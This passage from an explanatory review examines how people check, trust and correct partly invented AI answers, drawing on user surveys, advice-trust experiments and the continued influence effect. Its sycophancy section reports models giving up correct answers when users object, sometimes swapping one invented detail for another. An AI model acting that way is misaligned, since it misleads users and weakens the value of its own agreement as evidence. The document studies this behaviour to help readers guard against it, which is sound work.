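Telling readers where a system tends to fail looks more promising. In one study in the review, describing a system's typical errors helped people check for errors and rely on the system appropriately in three kinds of task. For references, such a notice could tell readers to compare the author list with the publisher's record, since authors were the least accurate field for all nine models that Chen and colleagues tested. Highlighting doubtful words has also changed people's behaviour in experiments, and a probe that marks invented names could provide the highlights. Blanchard and colleagues doubt that companies will readily adopt this for their own chatbots.

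Of the 890 people who gave Kelley and colleagues a usable reply, 75% said they check answers at least sometimes, and 25% mentioned comparing answers with other sources. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones may be lower. About 11% said they check when an answer looks suspicious, absurd or contrary to what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that this habit fails when an answer contains only errors that are hard to detect. A plausible mix of true and invented details may therefore go unchecked.

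In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 computer engineering students how they identify false answers. Slightly more than half of the relevant comments described direct impressions, such as an answer seeming illogical or too general. The rest described some kind of verification, but about 30% of these involved going back to the same model to ask for a source or its confidence. One student had received a scientist's biography with dates, education and achievements, and found out only by looking online that some of these details were wrong or invented.

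### Trusting an adviser after false advice

Someone who finds one invented detail has a reason to doubt the rest of the answer, because errors tend to occur together. But people do not reliably become more cautious after receiving false advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In the third, 420 students answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received advice from an AI assistant on five of them. Some discussed each question with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular option, and others saw only a one-line recommendation.

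For the first four questions, the assistant was either always right or always wrong. For the last, it argued against an answer that the student had right and was about 95% sure of. The table shows how many of the students who had conversations gave up this right answer:

| Feedback during the experiment | Earlier advice always right | Earlier advice always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
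| Students learned no answers | 38% | 48% |

Students became much more careful with a bad adviser when they received feedback, but no more careful without it. The difference between 38% and 48% without feedback could be due to chance.

The students resisted false advice to some extent. In the earlier conversations without feedback, when the assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them of 81% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones. But the group that had only these conversations was just as easy to mislead at the end. These averages come from different groups, so they don't show that the same individuals who rejected a false claim went on trusting its source.

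In the second experiment, which also gave no feedback, students who had received only false advice rated their adviser as wrong more often than students who had received only true advice (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale). The adviser still persuaded 89% of them on the last question, which they had been unsure about, compared with 90% of the other group. Noticing that an adviser is often wrong therefore does not necessarily change whether people accept its next answer.

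The assistant in these experiments argued for entirely wrong answers, so the results apply only indirectly to partly true ones. A closer match is the assistant in the first experiment that had been right on two of four questions. With feedback, it persuaded 80% of students on the last question, compared with 95% for an assistant that had always been right and 61% for one that had always been wrong. The experiments also differ from ordinary chatbot use because the students could not look anything up and the model was told to persuade them. Ordinary chatbots may still be just as fluent.

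Even explicit evidence of errors can have only a modest effect on how much people value an AI tool. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people a tool that failed on one, three or five of ten diagrams. The participants then bid to use the tool on a new task, which paid $0.50 if the tool succeeded. Average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21, respectively. If the tool had kept failing at the same rates, the expected reward would have fallen by $0.20, from $0.45 to $0.25, but bids fell by only $0.06. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have expected a different success rate.

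### What happens when a user objects

If a reader notices that the venue in the MuSR reference is wrong and tells the model, it may give the right venue, give another wrong one, or repeat EMNLP. If a reader wrongly objects to a correct venue, the model may still change it.

Shoufan and Esmaeil's students had seen most of these outcomes. One described a model that gave a series of failed solutions and then returned to the first. Another said the model gave a wrong answer and then "kept digging deeper". A third noticed that if a student supplied a wrong solution, the model reworked the problem and arrived at the student's answer.

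Changing an answer to agree with the user, whatever the evidence, is a form of *sycophancy*. Researchers sort the changes by whether the answer was right before and after the objection:

| First answer | Answer after the objection | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Progressive sycophancy |
| Right | Wrong | Regressive sycophancy |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | None |
| Wrong | The same | None |

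*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested how ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro responded to objections to their answers to mathematical and medical questions. It reports sycophancy in 58.19% of cases. This total includes the 43.52% of cases in which a wrong answer became right, which the paper calls "progressive sycophancy", and the 14.66% in which a right answer became wrong. The name has made these results easy to misread, since about three quarters of the changes were improvements.

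The 14.66% still understates how readily the models gave up right answers, because it is a share of all cases, including those in which the first answer was wrong. If *r* is the share of cases that began with a right answer, the models abandoned right answers at a rate of

0.1466 / *r*

The improvements made up 43.52% of cases and all began with a wrong answer, so *r*, the share of cases that began with a right answer, is at most 56.48%. The models therefore gave up at least 26% of their right answers when someone objected.

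Plain disagreement improved the most answers, while objections that cited a source changed the most answers from right to wrong. A user who cites a misleading web page could therefore lead a model to drop a correct answer more easily than a user who only expresses doubt.

Newer tests separate the two kinds of change more carefully. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures only changes from right to wrong, using objections that escalate from simple disagreement to citations. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions, includes only conversations in which the first answer was right, about 540,000 in all. Because the model first answered correctly, a later change to the false answer is more likely to reflect pressure from the user than ignorance.

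The results also depend on which model grades the answers. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) criticises SycEval for treating every change of answer as sycophancy, and repeats its test on GPT-5.6-Luna. One grading model flagged 93 of 400 cases (23%) and another flagged 40 (10%). About half of the flagged changes went from right to wrong. Even the higher rate is far below the 58% for the 2024 models, but the graders differ so much that the size of the improvement is uncertain.

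A model should change its answer when the user offers a good reason and keep it when the user only insists. Pulipaka and colleagues score these as two separate rules, and Sinha (*SycoBench-600*, 2026) calls the combination *correction selectivity*. Sinha tested seven assistants on 600 multiple-choice items and found that a model that readily changed its answers did not necessarily accept the right suggestions and resist the wrong ones. A model that always accepts the user's suggestion would fix every error the user correctly identified, but it would also adopt every error the user introduced.

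This limits what a reader can learn from a model's agreement. If half of the first answers in SycEval had been right, the models would have accepted 87% of justified objections and 29% of unjustified ones. A user who was 50% sure of an objection could become 75% sure after the model accepted it (0.87 / (0.87 + 0.29) = 0.75). An apology such as "You're right, the paper appeared at ICLR" is some evidence for ICLR, but much weaker evidence than the conference's own record.

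None of these tests measures how often a model replaces one invented detail with another. This is likely to happen, because a model told only that the venue is wrong still has to name one. Some errors also persist however the question is worded, so an objection alone may not produce the right answer. Giving the model the correct venue avoids the problem for that detail, but the model's agreement is then weak evidence that the venue is correct, because it might have agreed to a wrong one too.

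Telling a model about its errors may not make it more careful either, as the feedback in the word-pair experiments showed.

The sycophancy tests mostly use questions with a single answer, but a partly true answer may contain several invented details, and an objection usually concerns only one. If an answer has three invented details and a reader has a 25% chance of noticing each, independently of the others, the reader will notice at least one in 58% of cases (1 − 0.75³) and all three in fewer than 2% (0.25³). Nearly every reader who noticed an invented detail would therefore miss another. The model's apology might also make readers think the rest of the answer had been checked, though the studies above did not test this.

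### What stays in memory after a correction

A reader may accept a correction and still keep using the false information, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. In an experiment that Johnson and Seifert published in 1994, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. They read early on that a cupboard had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and later read a correction saying that it had been empty. They remembered the correction, but many still mentioned the paint and gas when they had to explain features of the fire, such as the thick smoke.

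One explanation is that learning the cupboard was empty rules out the paint as a cause of the fire without supplying another, so people fall back on the paint. Consistent with this, readers relied on the paint less when the correction came with another cause, such as evidence of arson. Another explanation is that the false statement comes to mind more easily than the correction. This memory failure is similar to a source-monitoring error, since the person remembers the content but not that someone withdrew it.

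In 2020, Walter and Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with more than 6,500 people and found that corrections removed most of the influence of false information, leaving a small effect on average (a correlation of −0.05). Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false statement, which suggests that a model's correction of its own claim may work better than one from another source. They worked less well after a delay or when people had seen the false statement several times. In 2010, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang found that explicit warnings about this lingering influence reduced it but did not remove it.

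How fully a reader can correct a partly true answer probably depends on whether the invented detail explains anything else. A reader who finds the wrong conference in a reference can simply replace it with the right one. But if a novelist's biography includes an invented prize, the reader may already have used it to explain why the novelist's books sell so well. The reader may then learn that the prize is invented without revising the explanation that relied on it.

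Readers can't correct a false detail they don't notice. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh found in 2010 that people who missed a wrong name in a question sometimes gave that name as an answer on a later general knowledge test, even though they had originally known the right one. Similarly, in the misinformation effect, people report having seen a detail that was only suggested to them.

### How a reader can check a mixed answer

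A reader who can't check everything should start with the claim that answers the question. In the Murakami answer, that is the prize, not the description of the novels. Checking whatever is easiest to find tends to confirm the true facts that anchor the answer, and choosing at random is little better. If one of 20 claims is false, a reader who checks three has a 15% chance of finding it. Exact dates, numbers and lesser-known names are worth checking even when they don't look suspicious.

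Readers need to check the link between two details as well as the details themselves. For a reference, this means finding the publisher's record and comparing every field with it, including the number of authors. For a biography that says someone won an award, it means finding one reliable source that connects the person with the award. A source that doesn't mention the award leaves the claim unconfirmed.

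A reader can ask the model again in a new conversation, without mentioning the suspected answer. This can help to find doubtful details, but details that stay the same may still be wrong. A reader with two conflicting versions can also ask the model to compare them. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that models accept a user's counterargument more readily when it is a reply to their own answer than when they judge both answers side by side.

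To correct an error, the reader should give the model the text of a reliable source and ask it to compare every claim in the answer with that text. If the reader only says that the venue is wrong, the model may guess again, and if the reader supplies a correction without a source, it may agree whether or not the correction is right. The reader then has to check the whole revised answer against the source, since the model may have changed something that was right. In any notes, the reader should replace the false detail with the correct one, not just cross it out, and reconsider any conclusion that depended on the false detail.
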